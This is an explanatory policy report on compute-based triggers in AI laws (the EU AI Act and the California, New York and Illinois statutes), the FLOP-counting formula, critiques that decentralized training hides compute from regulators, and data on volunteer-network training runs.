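# Training-compute, capability and deployment triggers for AI regulation as training decentralizes

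## Regulatory triggers and the training-compute threshold

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. Once training an AI model has used more than that number, its developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers, publishing safety documents and reporting accidents. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations in the AI Act of 2024. California set one ten times higher, at 10^26, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois use California's figure in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

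All four laws concern general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and target the few whose misuse or failure could cause very large-scale damage. California's SB 53 describes the danger as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than a billion dollars of property, for instance because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon.

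Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is harmless in itself, and legislators could have tied regulatory duties to other triggers. A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do specified things. A release trigger applies when the developer offers the model to others, a deployment trigger when somebody puts it to use, and a developer-size trigger when the company's revenue or research budget is large enough. Lawmakers chose compute when the largest training runs took place inside single data centers. Engineers can now spread one run over several distant sites, and groups of volunteers have trained smaller models over the ordinary internet, so the choice is in dispute again.

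### Trigger, obligation and evidence

Every trigger-based AI rule has three parts. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or its developer under a legal obligation. The obligation is what the developer must then do. The evidence is whatever a regulator can use to establish that a developer has met the trigger.

California's trigger is a training total above 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a public database of AI laws. Among other obligations, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. The report provides little evidence of training compute, because the statute doesn't include compute in the required contents, which range from the languages a model supports to the restrictions on its use. The developer initially calculates the total itself and decides whether the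 law applies.

The European arrangement gives the regulator more information. A company must notify the European Commission when the compute used to train its model passes 10^25 operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). New York's requirements fall somewhere in between. The largest developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office may require more information, and it decides whether to ask for compute figures.

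A legislature may pick a trigger that tracks danger well but have no way to tell when a company meets it, or it may pick one that anyone can check but that has little to do with danger. Better monitoring could address the worry that a regulator cannot see a training run, but not the worry that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one, which is a problem with the trigger itself.

### Counting operations

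A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus a scale (for example, 12.345 as 12345 × 10^-3). FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed, which chip makers advertise. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article from the Institute for Law & AI, compare FLOP to the distance a car has traveled.

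One of two ways to calculate a training run's total compute is from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Nvidia's A100 processor is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 40,000 A100s running for a little over thirteen weeks. A real run would take longer because chips do not work at their rated speed throughout.

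The other way starts from the model and needs no machines at all:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their text, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backward through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as much computation and adds 4 FLOP.

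A model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10^11) trained on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10^13) takes about 6 × N × D = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 170 trillion tokens or make it larger. The formula is an approximation that leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those in use. But the developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can estimate the total in advance.

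Regulators accept more than one method of measuring training compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows a developer either to track its processor use or to estimate operations from the model's architecture, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Heim and Koessler think the choice matters little as long as the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a ten percent difference between a developer's estimate and a regulator's equals less than a month of growth.

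### The lines in the statutes

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Having those capabilities is one way for a model to be classified as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that the EU's 2026 package of amendments left the figure unchanged. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, without a new law, when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

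The Commission also uses compute in two other rules. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or images, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a base model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

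In California, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies to an earlier model. An amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, gives New York's RAISE Act a nearly identical definition. An earlier version of the Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final text leaves them out. A distilled model is therefore outside the definition unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

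Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same 10^26 threshold and the same rule on later modifications. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives that threshold for the signed Act too. In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

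A model halfway through training may not yet have used 10^26 operations, so a law that applied only to frontier models would not cover the run until it was nearly over. California and New York address this by defining a frontier developer to include a person who has started training and "has used, or intends to use" the required amount. The engrossed Illinois text covers a person who "initiates the training" of a frontier model and does not mention intention, though a court might read the two wordings the same way.

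The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A later federal executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models but sets no compute figure, leaving that to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm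 says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 for now, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold and the threshold stays the same, a rule written for a few companies will cover many more.

### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Pistillo and colleagues give largely the same account of compute's attractions. (Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

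The first reason to use compute as a regulatory trigger is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss tends to come with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and people will also rely on it more widely, so its failures will do more damage. Compute is thus linked to risk through three correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call it a very crude proxy.

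Training compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate easily. Test scores are harder to use in law, because benchmarks go out of date and a developer can adjust its score on a particular test without changing much else about the model. Training compute is harder to game. With a given architecture and algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms weaken this argument because they deliver the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler treat them as ordinary progress rather than evasion, and say the threshold must adapt to them.

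Training compute is also known early, because a company about to train a model on tens of thousands of processors will have calculated the total for its own budget. A legislature can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the weights from theft during the run, whereas test results and user numbers come too late to trigger those duties.

Outsiders can also check training compute. A cloud company that rents out processors knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm a compute figure without looking at the customer's data or model design. This works best when one provider hosts the whole run. Heim and Koessler give that condition little weight, but verifiability is the part of their case that training across many sites weakens most.

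Finally, a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which can't afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the processors costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. A fixed threshold protects smaller organizations less as prices fall. The law-review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by analysts at the Center for a New American Security that the cost of a 10^26 model will drop from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The two 2024 figures for 10^26 differ by about a factor of two, so such estimates are rough, but the downward trend is not in dispute.

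California wrote some of this reasoning into its statute. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. Any replacement for the compute threshold will have to meet these criteria reasonably well.

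Both papers propose using compute to select models for closer examination and for little else. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" and propose that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. Passing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, perhaps with a few precautions that the developer can drop if the tests find nothing. The test results should then decide which safeguards the developer has to keep. Heim and Koessler compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess their systemic risks. A user count is a weak measure of how harmful a platform is, but it is enough for that purpose. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the compute threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and add that it needs a mechanism for updating.

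The statutes mostly follow this design. California requires a large developer to publish a framework that sets out its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses its models against them, and what it does when a model reaches one. Compute determines who has to write the framework, but crossing 10^26 does not oblige anyone to install a particular safeguard, and what happens afterwards depends on the developer's assessments.

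### Pre-training, post-training and training in many places

Developers train a large model in stages. Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model more useful, such as fine-tuning it on selected examples or using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and software rewards the good ones.

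The statutes depart from Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. They also note that downstream companies fine-tune the same model again and again, so a full count would have to be updated repeatedly. The American states nevertheless include the developer's later modifications, and a recital of the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The legislators' choice looks better now than it did in 2024. Heim and Koessler already reported that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and their percentages predate the spread of "reasoning" models, which undergo extensive reinforcement learning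 after pre-training.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes distinguishing two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization runs a single training job across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, in more than one data center. Developers do this mostly because of electricity, since the largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts and several medium-sized sites are easier to supply than one giant one. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the computers and no one party controls the run. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained on processors on different continents. The example is imperfect, since they also note that no project had achieved full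 decentralization when they wrote.

Both arrangements benefit from low-communication training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies exchange and average what they have learned. In an illustration by Kryś and colleagues, a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of after every step then raises the share of time that processors spend working from about 6 percent to 97 percent.

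The formula C ≈ 6ND does not depend on where training happens. A model that needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in one building needs about as many in ten buildings or on a thousand volunteers' machines, and the European presumption still applies to it. Decentralized training changes the evidence available, because the whole run may not be visible from any single cloud company or power connection. It may also be unclear who owes the obligation. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might cover volunteers training a model together. Neither law applies before January 2027, so no court has yet had to decide whether strangers who lend their processors to the same run are acting in concert.

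## The argument that unobservable compute cannot anchor regulation

Some critics of compute thresholds argue that a regulator cannot base legal duties on a quantity it has no way to observe, such as the compute that a scattered group of volunteers puts into a model. Their argument has four premises:

1. A trigger binds only if an enforcer can establish that a developer has met it.
2. Regulators establish training compute from large, visible sites, from cloud providers' records and from developers' own reports.
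3. Spreading training over many sites or many parties removes these sources.
4. Regulators can establish a model's capabilities, release or deployment without them.

The conclusion is that legislators should base obligations on capability, release or deployment instead of training compute. Several writers have made parts of this argument, but those who worry most about hidden training mostly do not draw that conclusion.

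### Where the argument comes from

Zach Harned raised an early version of this worry in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, which the law firm Fenwick published while California's SB 1047 was still a bill. President Biden's executive order set some reporting duties for single data centers with very fast internal networks and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A developer that linked several smaller sites might train a frontier model without any of them qualifying. SB 1047 used the same figures but did not require one data center to reach them, which already partly addressed the problem.

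Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, developed the argument later in 2024, after the governor had vetoed SB 1047. His essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, appeared in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball already thought that thresholds would fail because compute gets cheaper and developers learn to use it more efficiently. He added that training across several data centers could make runs "less legible to the state" by hiding how much compute a developer uses. (He calls this decentralized training, but Kryś and colleagues would call it distributed.)

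Ball's example is "know your customer" rules, which would require data centers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. Such rules need a cutoff, or every small customer would have to be identified too. Ball points out that an evader could learn from a published cutoff how much compute it can use at any one facility without being identified.

He hedges the argument heavily. He does not expect OpenAI or any other leading company to hide its training, and he thinks it unlikely that millions of people will train frontier models on their home computers. He also did not know whether developers could split a run among data centers with different owners or different hardware. He does not propose capability or release triggers as a replacement. He doubts that governments can control AI development at all, and wants them to build institutions that can cope with AI.

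In 2025, Kryś and colleagues extended the worry to training that nobody controls, which may leave regulators with no obvious person to hold accountable. They don't ask for obligations to move either. Low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but not how much they need, so Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead and compute to stay relevant. They recommend better customer checks, better workload monitoring and more research on detecting divided runs.

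### Compute structuring

Banks must report large cash deposits, and some depositors split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. In the AI equivalent, compute structuring, a developer divides a training run so that no single part reaches a reporting threshold. Ansari (2026) draws the same comparison in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 technical mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips. Kryś and colleagues think that low-communication training makes structuring much more feasible, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

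The effect of structuring depends on what the threshold counts. Some thresholds apply to a facility or a customer's account, like the cloud rules Ball discusses. If every part of a run is below such a threshold, nobody has to report anything. The thresholds in the EU AI Act and the American state laws apply to the model's total training compute, which is the same however a developer divides the run.

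Kryś and colleagues describe structuring as a way to evade thresholds on a model's training compute. That is right about detection, but the legal duty remains. A developer that stays silent has broken the law, and the regulator has lost a source of evidence that could have proved it. (This distinction is an inference from the statutes. Kryś and colleagues do not draw it.)

### The claim that AI compute is just computing

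Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a broader claim. *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), the first version of his argument, rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern. He sees what people call AI as the current output of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. *It's just distributed computing* concludes that governing AI capabilities would require control of all four parts, or "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate specific applications of machine learning instead. Ansari calls his position the strongest skeptical one in the literature and adds that, if distributed training keeps scaling, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically.

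Mueller's claim does not depend on low-communication training. If he is right, a threshold is misconceived even when every run takes place in one building. It is most persuasive against proposals to control AI capability in general. A threshold of 10^26 operations is much narrower, because it selects a few developers and asks them for documents. California can require a safety framework from a company without controlling the networks or software that everyone else uses, just as a state can tax large companies without controlling commerce. (The comparison is not from Mueller's critics; it follows from what the statutes require.)

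Mueller's objection has more force against ambitious schemes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, examines a plan under which governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all sizable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track chip production and restrict research on distributed training. Barnett favors keeping this option open, but concedes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer processor. He and Mueller would agree at that point, but they disagree about how far away it is.

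### Does a trigger need an observer?

A trigger plausibly binds only if an enforcer has some way to find out whether a developer has crossed it, since otherwise a dishonest developer would have no reason to comply. But the argument about decentralized training requires a stronger premise, that the enforcer must be able to observe the crossing independently, and much ordinary law doesn't work that way. Taxpayers declare their own income and companies prepare their own accounts. Authorities check a small share of these reports and punish the people they catch lying. A company has reason to report accurately if it expects to lose more from a false report than from an honest one, which requires some chance of discovery and a large enough penalty.

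The AI Act has such a penalty. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience yet of how well the fines deter.

Self-reporting works better when someone else holds a matching record. Tax offices get more accurate figures for wages, which employers also report, than for cash earnings. A cloud provider's billing records provide a similar check on reported training compute. Splitting a run across several providers weakens that check, but the developer must still report and can still be fined. The tax comparison is this report's own, but Barnett makes a related point from the other side of the debate. He writes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs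 may not be directly applicable to regimes that rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks. California's law relies largely on such reports.

Barnett adds that these regimes give governments considerably less assurance, and therefore less safety. Under the ban he examines, training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Discovering a violation after training is not enough, because governments could hardly verify that the developer had deleted every copy of the model. The stronger premise is therefore about right for a ban on training but too demanding for a duty to publish a safety framework.

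### What regulators rely on today

Part of the evidence for this argument comes from the case for compute governance itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls compute detectable because training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which nobody can buy or use inconspicuously. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* states the same assumption, that governments can easily track training while only a handful of large companies can afford it, and adds that governments would have to scramble if training over the internet caught up.

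But regulators do not yet make much use of visible sites or cloud records. Ansari finds that the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three established an independent technical way to check the figures or to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The order's requirement that cloud companies report on some customers showed that such reporting was administratively possible, but nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a customer tried to deceive.

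So decentralization mainly threatens evidence that advocates of compute governance hope to collect in the future, and regulators would keep most of the evidence they use now. This weakens the claim that existing thresholds have lost their basis in evidence, though it also means that this basis was never very solid.

Some of that evidence could be available sooner than the rest. Ansari rates cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of electricity use and physical inspections as deployable today. Software that classifies workloads from power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only in cooperative settings. Its accuracy falls when developers split training among providers. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training. On-chip meters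 that count operations still need research and development.

A regulator can also establish how much compute a run used after it has finished. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting against illicit distributed runs. Wherever a run takes place, somebody has to rent or buy the chips and pay for the electricity. But Heim and Koessler estimate that a run at the European threshold costs about $7 million, which is small enough to hide by splitting it among several suppliers. Accounting evidence is likely to be more useful at the American threshold, where a run costs ten times as much.

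If the weights become public, the formula C ≈ 6ND offers another route. An investigator can count the parameters, N, in the published file. For a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them in use on every token, 10^25 operations corresponds to about 17 trillion training tokens. The investigator then has to find out only whether the developer trained on more than that, which documents, employees or the developer's own statements might settle. The estimate would be least reliable for models with a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training. (This method is an inference from the formula. Ansari and Rahman do not propose it in these terms.)

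### A company that reports, a developer that hides and a network without an accountant

"Unobservable compute" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

Spreading a training run over several data centers changes almost nothing when a known company reports its compute. The company knows the total from its own planning, which is why the AI Act requires early notice, according to the Act's *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The notification includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Epoch AI considers compute easy to track even across many smaller data centers, as long as they are still large and connected by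 a dedicated fiber network. The statutes mainly target the largest developers, which belong in this category.

Ball worries about developers that hide their compute. In that case the loss of corroborating records matters, because the developer's own report is missing or false. Kryś and colleagues note that detecting a divided run will be hard unless cloud providers share information, and that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow. Chip tracking and whistleblowers may still expose the developer, but a small, loyal team with its own hardware could escape notice for a long time. As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model with systemic risk that it was not notified of, on criteria that are not limited to training compute, but the Commission must first learn that the model exists.

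A volunteer network may have the opposite problem. Its compute need not be secret. In the peer-to-peer designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, participants check each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and a network that verifies contributions could presumably add them up. It might then keep a better public record of its training compute than most companies do. But it lacks a person with the legal duty to count the operations, notify the authorities and pay any fine. This reading goes further than Kryś and colleagues, who group the lack of accountability with the loss of detectability.

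European guidance covers part of this case. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That is enough for current projects that have an organizer, and Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that had done without central coordination entirely. The guidance would be harder to apply to a network with no coordinator. A capability trigger would not solve this problem, since somebody would still have to run the test and report the result. A release trigger might do better if one identifiable person publishes the model, but under the guidance a site that merely hosts the file does not become its provider.

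Regulators can also write rules for cases where the compute figure is unknown. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when a company modifying another developer's model cannot find out how much compute went into the original, the Commission's guidelines replace the usual one-third test with fixed thresholds. A legislature could extend this idea by presuming that a published model of a certain size had crossed the compute threshold unless its publisher showed otherwise. Regulators could apply that presumption without observing the training.

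### The symmetry objection

Moving obligations to capability makes sense only if capability is harder to hide than compute. A developer willing to conceal its training can also conceal its test results, leave out tests for dangerous capabilities or run no tests at all. Article 101 lets the Commission impose the same maximum fine for misleading information about compute as for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. If those fines are too weak to produce an honest compute report, it is hard to see why they would produce an honest test report. This objection is an inference from Article 101, and neither Ball nor Kryś and colleagues raise it.

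Once a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to it, outsiders can test its capabilities, but they cannot measure its training compute directly from the finished model. A capability trigger then has an advantage over a compute trigger, though testing well is difficult. A release trigger needs even less evidence, because the offer is public.

If the developer keeps the model to itself, training compute may be easier to observe than capability or deployment. Large-scale training leaves evidence such as invoices, chip purchases and electricity use, while a capability test may leave only a file on the developer's computer. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but can run on a single cluster of only a few, and he concludes that restricting training is much easier than containing a dangerous model afterwards. A deployment trigger would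 therefore do little about a developer that trained and used a model in secret.

### Moving obligations or adding triggers

Even if regulators could no longer observe much training compute, they would not have to abandon compute thresholds. They could keep the threshold for developers who report and add another trigger for those who don't. The sources closest to the argument favor some version of this. Ansari thinks regulators must eventually supplement mechanisms tied only to training compute with evaluations of capability or output, mainly because algorithms are improving, which would be a problem even if every training run were visible. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate models in use, calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage but not a regime for what happens afterward. Mueller does want to abandon general controls on AI, but because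 he thinks AI is not a separate object of regulation, an objection he would hold however visible training was.

The EU already combines the two approaches. Crossing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Harned noted in 2024 that this second route might defeat attempts to stay under the threshold. The Commission decides which models count as general-purpose in a similar way. In its guidelines, it calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable criterion at present, allows exceptions in both directions, and leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

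## How far training has decentralized, and whether the frontier stays centralized

Decentralized training deprives regulators of evidence only if developers can train large models that way. Large companies already train leading models across several sites. Networks of independent contributors have trained much smaller models, and their largest run with a published compute budget used about a twenty-first of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

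### One company, several sites

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center each, according to Kryś and colleagues, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how far apart the sites were. Electricity needs will probably lead other developers to do the same. The largest training runs may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares to the power needs of New York City. Epoch AI describes decentralizing training as using ten one-gigawatt sites instead of one ten-gigawatt site.

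These companies connect their sites with optical fiber instead of depending on the ordinary internet. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. A one-gigawatt site is hard to overlook, and a regulator has the same company to question however many sites it uses.

### What contributor networks have trained

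*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty providers contributed hardware from five countries, but at most 14 machines, with 112 Nvidia H100 processors in total, worked at once. Each machine trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, and then all of them spent one to seven minutes averaging their results.

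The model was weak. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. It answered 32.7 percent of questions correctly, while guessing would give 25 percent. A smaller Llama 2 model from Meta, trained in an ordinary cluster on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7 percent.

Lidin and colleagues' own model, Covenant-72B, was a large step up. It has 72 billion parameters, and a network of participants ("peers") trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors and kept a full copy of the model. The peers trained separately for 20 minutes, compressed their changes to less than a hundredth of the original size, and exchanged them in about 70 seconds. A validator program scored each contribution partly by whether it reduced the model's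 loss on sample data, and a blockchain called Bittensor handled coordination and rewards. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, with at most 20 contributing to any one round.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several common-sense tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models differ in training data and methods. The result shows that a contributor network can match an open model of similar size from 2023, about three years earlier.

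The startup Pluralis Research then trained a model on much less powerful equipment, mostly consumer graphics cards. From 14 May to 23 June 2026 it trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora*. The company divided the model into seven stages so that no contributor had to store all of it. Outsiders supplied 330 machines in total, with about 60 connected at a time. The network processed about 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional cluster.

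Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP for the whole run. The formula 6ND gives 2.6 × 10^22, about a sixth less, so it is only a rough estimate. Avraham's evidence on quality is narrower than Lidin's. The training loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a normal cluster, but the reference run covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. It also used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not of compression.

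| Run | Outside participants | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 30 providers, at most 14 machines at once | 6 × 10^22 | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | at least 70 peers, at most 20 per round | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/21 | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines, about 60 at once | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/320 | 1/3,200 |

Some projects advertise more parameters than Covenant-72B. *Orion-100B*, a post by the company Macrocosmos, describes its own model with about 100 billion. A model of that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold, 15 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. 0G, a vendor of decentralized AI infrastructure, advertises 107 billion parameters for its DiLoCoX system, but its own comparison table lists DiLoCoX as a general training framework and Covenant-72B as a single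 training run.

The most ambitious proposal comes from the network that trained Covenant-72B, which was planning a trillion-parameter model in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If the model used every parameter for each token, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on about 1.7 trillion would cross the European threshold. Models of that size usually activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the total proportionally.

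### Every run so far had a coordinator

None of these three runs fully fits the definition of decentralized training, because an identifiable organization made the important decisions in each. Lidin's team extended the Covenant-72B training schedule when fewer peers than expected turned up, and later adjusted a setting when progress slowed. It also did the final fine-tuning itself, outside the network. Prime Intellect chose who could contribute to INTELLECT-1.

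Pluralis kept even more control. Its admission service checked each machine's hardware, connection and software. It rejected 99.98 percent of about 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full, and admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that tried. Contributors also needed credentials that expired, so the company could remove a contributor by not renewing theirs. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, and Avraham and colleagues measured those stages at about 30 percent of the network's computing capacity.

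Pluralis could apparently have assembled the complete model, because it had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of the model to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues' claim that no single party ever possesses the complete model therefore seems to hold only for the outside contributors. This matters to a regulator looking for someone to hold responsible. A legal order to Pluralis could probably have stopped the run, or at least removed its first and last stages. Kryś and colleagues worry that true peer-to-peer networks would have no off-switch, and they say that the developers of these systems recognize the problem but have no clear solution.

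These runs were also easy to observe. Prime Intellect and Pluralis published live dashboards, and Pluralis's showed training loss, speed, and the number and location of machines. Covenant-72B's peers registered on a public blockchain. A project that recruits strangers has to advertise, so large volunteer runs are likely to stay visible.

### Whether contributor networks can catch up

Epoch AI reviewed over a hundred papers for its December 2025 analysis of training over the internet. The analysis separates connection speed from processor supply.

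Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training runs at frontier scale are probably technically feasible, despite slow internet connections. If developers exchanged full updates after every batch of data over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years. Developers avoid this by exchanging updates less often, compressing them, and sending them while computation continues. Epoch AI estimates that better compression alone would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger with about 64 times the compute.

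Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, had earlier been less optimistic, telling Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible. Covenant-72B supports the more optimistic view up to 72 billion parameters, but nobody has combined all the methods at frontier scale.

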